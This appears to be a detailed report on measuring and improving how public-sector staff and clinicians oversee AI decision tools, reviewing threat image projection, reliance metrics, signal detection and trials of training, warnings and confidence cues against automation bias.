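Airports have long tested security staff during live work using threat image projection. Software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software inserted it. If so, the screener inspects the bag's image again without the insertion, so that the test does not hide a real threat. Otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

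In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find how many events are needed to measure a screener's performance. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a first indication, required 93 events per screener in the first six months. The recommended minimum for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, is 0.8, which required 214 events on average.

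By the last six months, reaching even 0.7 took 189 events because average hit rates had risen above 90%, leaving little difference between screeners to measure. An easy test is therefore a poor way to compare staff.

The scores predicted performance against real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners caught 79%. A screener whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a pass rate of about 85% instead of 79%. But hit rates were higher on projected images than in covert tests, so a screener who detects 90% of projected threats will probably detect fewer than 90% of real ones.

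It is less clear whether the technique improves screeners' performance. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites earlier work for the claim that it improves vigilance and detection, but includes no trial of its own. It is reasonable to expect some effect, because the inserted images let screeners see threats more often and give them feedback they would otherwise seldom get. Hit rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the data cannot show whether screeners became more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The study also had no comparison group that worked without projected images.

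In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images from a large European airport. In nearly one image in six, the inserted item did not line up naturally with the other objects, which made it easier to detect. The effect on the overall score was small. They calculate that the miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without these images. A department that plants errors in text should check for the same problem, such as an altered sentence in an asylum summary that reads differently from the sentences around it.

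The comparison with AI decision tools is imperfect because the X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study did not detect explosives automatically, so the screeners had no advice to follow or reject. The system also gave no usable false alarm rate for each screener. As in reliance drills, someone could therefore achieve an excellent hit rate by rejecting nearly every bag.

### Answers before and after advice

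When an officer's decision matches the tool's output, she may have followed the tool or reached the same conclusion by herself. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that measures based only on final accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) develops measures that can. The participant makes a decision, sees the advice, and then decides again. Only cases where the first decision and the advice disagree are informative. With two possible answers, these cases have four outcomes, because the participant either keeps her decision or switches, and either choice may be right or wrong.

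| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | Right | Right | She accepts good advice |
| **Wrong** | Right | Wrong | She relies on the tool too little |
| **Right** | Wrong | Right | She resists bad advice |
| **Right** | Wrong | Wrong | She relies on the tool too much |

Two rates summarise the table:

relative AI reliance = times she switched to right advice ÷ times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

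relative self-reliance = times she kept her right decision ÷ times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose an officer decides 100 claims, and the tool is right on 80 of them. On those 80, her first decision is wrong 20 times, and she switches to the tool's answer in 12 of those cases, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. On the other 20 claims, her first decision is right 15 times, and she keeps it in 9 of those cases, so her relative self-reliance is also 60%. If she never changes a decision that the tool agrees with, she ends up right on 81 claims. A colleague who always follows the tool is right on 80, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. Their accuracy is almost the same, but only the first officer would notice if the tool began to fail.

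He and colleagues used these measures to assess their practice session. Among all participants who took it, relative AI reliance fell from 38% to 30% and relative self-reliance from 64% to 61%. Neither change was statistically significant, but accuracy fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. The AI was also wrong much more often in the practice session than in the main task, which could have misled participants about its accuracy.

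For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the tool's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. An officer who first puts an overpayment at £400, sees the tool's estimate of £600 and settles on £550 has a weight of advice of 0.75. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) treats any positive weight as reliance and then checks whether following the advice would have improved the answer.

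All these measures change the task, which is their main drawback. An officer who has already committed to a decision may resist the tool more than she would at work, where she sees the tool's flag first. The measures also leave out cases where she and the tool make the same mistake.

### Telling discrimination from suspicion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing she is to say that she has found one of them. Here the officer is looking for wrong outputs. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, and overriding a right one is a false alarm. Her sensitivity is:

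d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. An officer who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however many she overrides. (Despite the name, d′ is different from the *d* in the formula for the final error rate, which is simply the hit rate.)

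In the earlier example, the suspicious officer's hit rate rose from 50% before her course to 60% after it, and her false alarm rate rose from 2% to 8%.

| | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the course: 50% and 2%** | 0.00 | −2.05 | 2.05 |
| **After the course: 60% and 8%** | 0.25 | −1.41 | 1.66 |

After the course, she overrides more often but is worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If the course had only made her more willing to override, a false alarm rate of 8% would have come with a hit rate of about 74%. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, her final error rate would then have risen from 6.8% to 9.8%. It actually rose to 11.2%, so about two-thirds of the increase came from her greater willingness to override and the rest from her poorer ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Feedback on wrong overrides might make her less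 quick to override, but improving her ability to spot wrong outputs requires practice or better evidence.

The calculation assumes that the officer's impressions of right outputs vary as widely as her impressions of wrong ones. Buser cites several studies that cast doubt on this assumption for X-ray images. For those images, a version of the measure with a ratio of 0.6 between the two spreads seems to fit better. With that ratio, the officer scores 1.49 before the course and 1.33 after it, so she still gets worse, but by less. Finding the right ratio for benefits claims would require data on those claims.

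A low d′ does not prove that the officer needs training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, notes that people can miss cues because of a poorly designed interface, too little time, lapses in attention, low motivation or lack of training.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an officer catches 8 of 10 seeded errors. Her score is 80%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 94%, so she might catch anywhere from about half of the tool's errors to nearly all of them. If she caught 80 of 100, the interval would be about 71% to 87%.

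Measuring false alarms takes at least as many cases, because the rates that matter are low. An officer who wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs has an 82% chance of making no false alarms in a test with 10 correct outputs, and an officer who wrongly overrides 8% still has a 43% chance. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the second officer's extra false alarms add more than five percentage points to the final error rate.

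Departments can learn about a group much sooner than about an individual. If 50 officers each see 20 seeded errors, the department has 1,000 results, enough to estimate the average hit rate to within a few percentage points. These are not 1,000 independent results, however, because each officer contributes 20 and some of the cases may be unusually easy or hard. The department can use the group result to judge whether the tool is safe to use with these staff, but not to decide which of them should have more training.

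### Why an override rate cannot show competence

Many systems can record how often staff override the output, so managers may be tempted to use this rate as a measure of oversight. The table shows three officers who each override 6.8% of the outputs of a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
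| **Discriminates very well** | 68.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| **Discriminates fairly well** | 50.0% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| **Overrides at random** | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 15.4% |

The department can't use the override rate alone to distinguish the best officer from the one who makes the tool's results considerably worse. It also has to know which outputs were wrong.

A change in the override rate is ambiguous. If overrides double in a month, staff may have become more suspicious of the tool, the tool may have become worse, or the department may have received a different mix of claims. The rate is still useful for deciding when to investigate. If a tool is known to make errors, a rate of zero over thousands of cases is strong evidence that nobody is correcting them.

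### A specimen test for the benefits officer

The officer's test uses 80 closed claims. Half are honest and half are fraudulent, and half of each group is flagged. The correct decisions come from full investigations of a random sample of past claims. If they came from staff's earlier refusals, the test would reward her for repeating her colleagues' mistakes.

She starts with two quiz questions: how many of every 100 flags are right, and which claimants the tool wrongly flags most often. She then decides the claims with her usual screen, evidence and time limits, a few each day over several weeks. She knows that some of her cases are tests, but not which ones or how many have wrong outputs. The system sends no decisions or letters on test claims. Her results might look like this:

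| Claim | Tool's output | Overrides | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest, flagged** | Wrong | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| **Fraudulent, flagged** | Right | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| **Fraudulent, not flagged** | Wrong | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| **Honest, not flagged** | Right | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

Her d′ is about 2.1 on flagged claims and 1.4 on unflagged ones. She is good at clearing honest people the tool flagged, but she misses more than half of the frauds it failed to flag. These misses are omission errors. Her hit rate at work is probably lower still, because unflagged frauds are much rarer there than in the test.

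The single mistake in the last row may be the most important result. In the earlier example, the department had 9,405 honest claims that the tool did not flag. If staff wrongly refused 5% of them, about 470 honest people would lose money, nearly as many as the 495 whom the tool wrongly flagged. Twenty test claims are too few to tell whether her error rate on such claims is 5% or 1%. The supervisor can get a better estimate from live work by having someone recheck every unflagged claim that she refuses.

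An operator who scores poorly on the cases where the tool was wrong should do a second session with new claims, deciding each one before she sees the tool's output and again afterward. If her first decisions are mostly right but she changes them to match the tool, she is trusting it too much and needs practice at disagreeing with it. If her first decisions are often wrong, she needs more training in assessing claims.

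## Trials of training and warnings

A department whose officers do badly on a test like this will probably send them on a course. To find out whether the course works, it would have to train a randomly chosen group of officers and compare how they and the untrained officers handle cases where the tool is wrong. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on warnings and short practice sessions. Qazi and colleagues, who studied doctors after a much longer course, trained everyone, so their trials did not test whether the course worked.

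### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

In a trial between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

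Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and left the recommendations for the other half unaltered.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings they cited for and against each one, their first-choice diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores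 were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the harm from wrong advice because they cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points, or 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

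On the same assumption, though, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians still scored about 62% for their first choice on the cases with planted errors. Many of them either resisted the wrong advice or never looked at it. It is hard to say how many would do so with other errors, since the result depends on how convincing these three errors were.

### What the missing control groups would show

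The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training reduced that vulnerability, because there was no untrained comparison group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The trained physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 30, the training more than halved the harm, but if they would also have lost 14, it gave no protection.

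Measuring how much the course reduces the loss from planted errors takes four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without the errors. The effect of the course is the difference between the trained and untrained physicians' losses, which is harder to measure than either loss alone. The researchers planned for 50 physicians, which they calculated was enough to detect an eight-point difference between two groups. Detecting an eight-point difference between two losses would take about four times as many, or 200. Such a trial is affordable, but few departments will run one for a single course.

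Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have raised a separate objection, that the effect resembles that of any inaccurate information. A doctor who reads a colleague's wrong note may do just as badly. To test this, the trial would need a group that received the same wrong recommendations attributed to a human expert, rather than an untrained group. If those physicians lost as much accuracy, the bias would not be specific to automation. Sánchez cites an experiment that made this comparison and found that the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The objection therefore looks sound, at least for physicians.

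The patient is no better off for knowing this, but it matters to whoever designs the course. If people defer to confident advice from any source, lessons on how language models work may address the wrong weakness, and staff might gain more from practice at checking advice of every kind. (An AI tool can still do more harm than a bad colleague, because it may give the same wrong advice to every officer in the department.)

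### When deferring to the tool would have been better

Another trial by the same group suggests that trained physicians can also trust a model too little. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the researchers trained 60 physicians and then randomly gave some of them a language model, with no planted errors, in addition to the usual reference sources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time.

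But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it, so on average they would have done better to copy its answers. A course that made them more suspicious might have protected them in the trial with planted errors but lowered their scores in this one. Neither trial tested whether a course can teach physicians to tell good recommendations from bad, a skill that would have helped them in both.

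The researchers conclude that their result underscores a critical need for AI education. The trial provides little support for this, since again everyone had the training and only access to the model differed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to physicians without testing any training. Sánchez reports that these physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Training may not explain the much larger gain in Pakistan. The physicians there started from 42.6%, so they had far more room to improve, and even with the model they scored slightly lower than Goh and colleagues' physicians did. The two trials also used different doctors and different models, so the gap between them could have several causes.

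Shorter courses raise the same problem. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do before working on cases with a chatbot. The chatbot improved their accuracy, but they could not tell when it had influenced them for better or worse. An officer in that position would not know which decisions to recheck.

### Warnings about AI error

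A warning takes seconds to read, so researchers can test warnings on far more people than they can test courses on. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants judged whether a patient had a fictitious disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. A supposed AI labelled 60 pictures, 50 correctly and ten incorrectly. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60:40 split between the colours. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, so anyone who looked properly could see when a label was wrong.

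In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI before they started. On the pictures where it was wrong, the error rates were:

- 13% among students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong
- 20% among those told that 80% were correct
- 29% among those told nothing about its accuracy

Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. Their evidence that the wording matters is weak, because the difference between the first two groups was far from statistically significant. The first group made significantly fewer errors than the students told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, by which time the uninformed students were following the AI more. The two earlier studies by Kim and Song that they cite also found no difference between the two wordings.

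The second experiment tested a vaguer warning on 198 online participants. Half read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Averaged over both versions of the task, participants who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the pictures with wrong advice, compared with 30% among those who did not. The warning did not visibly increase errors where the AI was right. On the hardest of those pictures, both groups were wrong about 6% of the time.

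The third experiment repeated the test with 243 new participants, and the warning's earlier benefit nearly disappeared. Warned participants were wrong on 32% of the pictures with wrong advice and unwarned participants on 35%, which was not a significant difference. In the two experiments combined, the error rates were roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without it, which is perhaps the fairest estimate of the warning's effect. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2023 experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong advice even after the researchers had told them about its limitations.

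The third experiment also included a group who did the task without AI. They were wrong on 4% of the pictures that the AI mislabelled for the other two groups. Over all 60 pictures, they were wrong on about 3%, while both groups with the AI were wrong on about 6%. The AI alone would have been wrong on 17%. People with the AI therefore corrected most of its mistakes but still did worse than people without it. Given these figures, a senior official should withdraw the tool rather than improve the warning.

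Knowing how often the AI was wrong did not stop people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, students who were told nothing about its accuracy followed its wrong advice most often, yet afterwards they made the best estimate of its error rate (22%, against an actual 17%). In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in both assisted groups said they had noticed errors.

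Unwarned participants in the third experiment kept making some of the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. They misjudged 24% of the kind of pictures it had got wrong, compared with 6% among participants who had never used it. Warned participants misjudged 15%, which was not significantly different from either figure. A department that withdraws a faulty tool should check whether its staff still make the tool's errors.

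All of this happened within about 15 minutes of the warning. A caseworker who reads a similar message on her first day will have seen thousands of outputs by the end of the year, and she may stop noticing a message that appears on every screen. A department cannot learn from Vicente and Matute's successes or their failure how long a warning stays effective.

### Practice on the tool's failures

A trainer can let people experience a tool's failures instead of just describing them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail.

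Those who had experienced misses later monitored the process more carefully and made fewer omission errors, so they caught more of the faults for which no alarm sounded. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and made as many commission errors. Experiencing misses seems to have taught them to doubt the absence of an alarm but not the diagnoses, so practice on misses would suit the benefits officer in the specimen test, whose main weakness was missing fraud that the system had not flagged.

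The study is small, 18 years old and about industrial alarms, so it suggests only that practice on one kind of failure may not protect against another. A trainer would do well to include every kind of error the tool makes.

In their hotel-review study, He and colleagues had participants practise with an AI, and accuracy fell afterwards. The order of the examples may have contributed. Among participants who saw the AI's failures first, the share who switched to its answer after disagreeing with it fell from 39% to 29%. Of those who saw its successes first, 14 went on to match or beat the AI's accuracy without simply copying it, compared with 11 in the group that did no such practice and nine in each of the other two practice groups.

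The differences between orders were not statistically significant, and the four groups had only 57 to 60 people each, so the gap between 14 and nine is weak evidence. The experiment measured the same people's accuracy before and after practice, in a session that took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could explain some of the fall. Still, the AI was wrong much more often in practice than in the real task, so the experiment is a fair warning against training staff on their tool's worst failures without telling them how rare those failures are.

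Vicente and Matute's second experiment and the fewer omission errors in the 2008 study suggest that training and instructions can reduce the errors automation bias causes, in some conditions and for some kinds of error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that neither can prevent the bias. If "prevent" means eliminate, nothing since contradicts that conclusion.

### Signals attached to individual cases

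A general warning leaves the officer to work out which outputs are wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested more specific help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three other language models, each from a different family.

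Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could therefore be large or barely enough to justify the effort. The two trials used different physicians and different models, so the results don't show that the cues restored about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial.

The two cues were presented together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The coloured light seems more likely, because it applies to a particular recommendation, while the accuracy figure is the same for every case. The 7.6-point difference also does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice or accepted more correct advice, although either would be better for patients.

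A greater worry is that the lights come from three other language models. These may readily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a fourth model's answer, but they are less likely to detect one they would make themselves, and models trained on similar text probably share many errors. When they share an error, the light would be green when the physician most needs a warning, giving her an extra reason to trust the wrong answer. The trial used planted errors, so it cannot show how often this would happen. Before buying such a system, a department should test it on errors that its own tool has made.

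A source the model did not use might provide a more independent signal for a fraud flag. HMRC's check for continuing employment worked this way.

### Whether experience can replace training

Departments could assign experienced staff to the riskiest tools if those staff could catch errors without special training. Sánchez describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

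| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to answer correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even they got most of those cases wrong. As the middle column shows, the three groups would look almost the same with a tool that was always right, so supervisors would not learn how differently they cope when it fails.

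Moderate experience added only five percentage points over the beginners. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a department cannot count on a year or two in the job to replace a training course. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found a much stronger effect of experience. The odds of showing automation bias were about one-eleventh as high for the more senior trainees as for the junior ones. But the figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small, and the trainees judged written descriptions instead of images.

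Long experience in these studies means experience of reading mammograms, much of it probably without AI. Bainbridge expected later recruits to lack this kind of skill. Such experience also protects people mainly when they can judge the case themselves. A claims officer without access to the relevant records cannot do that, however long she has worked there.

Experience does not remove omission errors either. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Both this study and the mammogram experiment were small and deliberately included many AI errors, so neither measures how often this would happen in a clinic.

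Neither study trained participants to use the tool as part of the experiment, so neither compared the effects of training and experience. A very experienced reader who misjudges more than half of the cases with wrong advice could clearly benefit from some form of help.

### The four approaches compared

The table shows how each approach affected performance when the advice was wrong and when it was right. If a trial reports only a combined score, the separate effects are unknown.

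| Approach | Who was tested | Comparison | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General AI literacy** (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*) | 44 physicians, all trained | Trained physicians without planted errors | Trained physicians still scored 14.0 points lower over all six cases. Effect of the course unknown | Effect of the course unknown |
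| **Warning with an error rate** (Vicente and Matute) | 175 students | No information on accuracy | Errors of 13% against 29% | No clear change |
| **General warning** (Vicente and Matute) | 198 and 243 online participants | No warning | Errors of 17% against 30%, then 32% against 35% | No clear change |
| **Practice on alarm failures** (Bahner and colleagues) | 24 participants | Being told that failures might occur | Fewer omission errors, no change in commission errors | Unknown |
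| **Practice on an AI's failures** (He and colleagues) | 234 online participants, 177 of whom practised | The same people before practice | No improvement | Possibly less acceptance of right advice. Overall accuracy fell |
| **Case-level cues** (Qazi and colleagues) | 72 trained physicians | Trained physicians without cues | Score rose 7.6 points over right and wrong advice together | Included in the same 7.6 points |

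General courses are the most common choice in practice but have the least evidence about their effects, which does not mean that they fail. Case-level cues have the most encouraging result with professionals, but that result comes from one preprint whose participants had already taken a course, so it is no reason to replace training with cues. A department choosing today could reasonably combine a short explanation of the tool's known errors, practice on a realistic mix of its outputs, and an independent check on the cases where it is most often wrong, though it would have to guess how well the combination works.

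### How far the medical results carry over

These effects probably run in the same direction in other public work, but their sizes don't carry over. Wrong advice has misled physicians reading case histories, radiologists looking at images and online participants comparing coloured cells. There is little reason to think benefits officers or police analysts are immune to it.

The size of the effect depends on conditions that differ between a medical trial and a benefits office. The physicians who received planted errors saw them in half of their cases, and the radiologists saw them in 30% of their test images. Most tools in use are wrong less often overall, which tends to make people less watchful. The physicians also had every relevant fact on the page, whereas a benefits officer may have to phone an employer to find out whether a flag is wrong.

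The form of the advice also matters. A language model often gives a doctor reasons for its diagnosis, which she can compare with what she knows, whereas a fraud flag comes with no reasons. None of these trials shows whether the lack of reasons makes an officer easier to mislead, because she has nothing to examine, or harder to mislead, because a bare flag is less persuasive than a fluent explanation.

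Asylum caseworkers who read AI summaries are closer to the physicians, since they also work with fluent text and can go back to the full record. But the physicians had to reject a wrong diagnosis, while a caseworker may need to notice that a summary has left something out. The closest evidence on noticing omissions comes from missed cancers and silent alarms, which involve images and machines rather than text.

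The people in the trials also differ from public-sector staff. HMRC's temporary staff had neither a physician's years of study nor 20 hours of training in AI, and the inexperienced radiologists may be a better guide to their performance than the experts. Physicians are also used to overruling advice, while a junior official may need a supervisor's signature to do so.

A department can test its own course in a trial on closed claims with known answers. Suppose it hopes to raise the share of wrong outputs that officers correct from 50% to 60%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement), each group would need to judge about 385 wrong outputs if every judgement were independent. But judgements by the same officer tend to be similar, so the trial needs more of them. If a tenth of the variation lies between officers and each officer sees 20 wrong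 outputs, the trial needs about 56 trained and 56 untrained officers.

A trial also has to include plenty of correct outputs. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a course that achieved the hoped-for improvement in catching errors but raised wrong overrides from 2% to 4% of correct outputs would increase the final error rate from 6.8% to 7.6%. A trial that counted only the errors caught would make this course look like a success. To detect the rise in wrong overrides, each group would have to judge more than 1,100 correct outputs, before allowing for differences between officers.

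## Experiments with officials, caseworkers and cadets

A department that cannot run its own trial can look at experiments on civil servants, caseworkers, teachers and army cadets, who are closer to its staff than physicians are. The researchers either compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI or gave similar people different advice. None of them assigned anyone to training, so the results are better evidence of how far people follow a tool than of what a course would change.

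### Whether slight knowledge of AI increases reliance on it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the opinion was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

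Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, based on familiarity with the subject, experience of using AI or programming, and two quiz questions. Holding other characteristics constant, they estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time after the AI advised them. This rose to 25% at moderate scores and fell to 16% at the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

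If a course moved people along this curve, a short introduction to AI could make a wary beginner more likely to follow a tool's errors. But the study compared different people at one time, not the same people before and after a course. Horowitz and Kahn also counted every change of answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so those who changed most often probably took more good advice as well as more bad. (Advice that is right about half the time, as this was, is worthless in a choice between two answers, but the participants had no way of knowing that.)

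It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". In the raw averages, reliance peaks near the middle of the sample, at a score of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published coefficients of the fitted curve put the peak at about 0.42, which is higher than at least three-quarters of participants scored. The people most inclined to follow the AI could therefore be average members of the public or unusually well-informed ones. The figure of 16% matches the curve at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

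The scores also measure something different from what an operator needs to know. Familiarity and experience make up 80% of the total, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both quiz questions. No question covered the weaknesses of the aircraft-recognition AI. More encouragingly, when the AI corrected a wrong first answer, accuracy rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70% among participants with the least confidence in their own ability, which the researchers inferred from practice scores.

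The curve is a good reason to test staff after a general course on AI, but it is too uncertain to justify withholding the course. It does not bear directly on teaching staff how a particular tool goes wrong.

### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn later repeated the aircraft experiment with a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

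| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice** | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| **Did not follow right advice, as a share of the same trials** | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |
| **Followed wrong advice, as a share of easy trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate)** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and third rows describe the same behaviour but divide by different totals. The first row's total includes trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The regression behind the third row uses only the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong and the researchers had the necessary participant data. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, the rates roughly double. The best figure for how often cadets follow a wrong recommendation is 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.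 The interval for the public is 15.0% to 21.3%, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The second row is harder to interpret. The researchers call it algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets reject good advice as often as the public does. But only about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected almost 90% of it. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so most of the correct advice must have agreed with their own answers, and keeping an answer that the advice supports is not a rejection.

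The paper describes an analysis limited to advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the count of 516 trials does not fit that description. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, so there were about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. Because 516 is close to that total, the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, the near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are not evidence that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms.

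### Whether training explains the cadets' results

All West Point cadets learn about AI and about making decisions with it. The researchers suggest that this training makes cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The study had no untrained cadets for comparison, so any other difference between cadets and the public could explain the difference in bias.

The most obvious candidate is skill at the task. The public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly in practice, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a system that supposedly knows more, while cadets who can recognise the aircraft can rely on their own judgement. The regression adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. But five practice rounds measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment probably removes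 only part of the effect of skill.

The public survey also took place in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots and their mistakes, while the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit. They may have tried harder than people filling in an online survey, or cared more about a military task.

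In the regression, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group. This counts against the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI in general. West Point might still have taught them something useful that the index does not measure, such as how to check evidence under pressure. The regression also did not reproduce the curve from the original survey, though 870 trials may be too few to detect it.

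The cadets paid more attention than the public did to how the researchers described the source of the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the source, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Trainers would want operators to respond to a tool's record, but here the description was no guide to accuracy, because the advice was right about half the time in either case. Officials who buy tools face a similar problem when a supplier says a product has been extensively tested but does not give the results.

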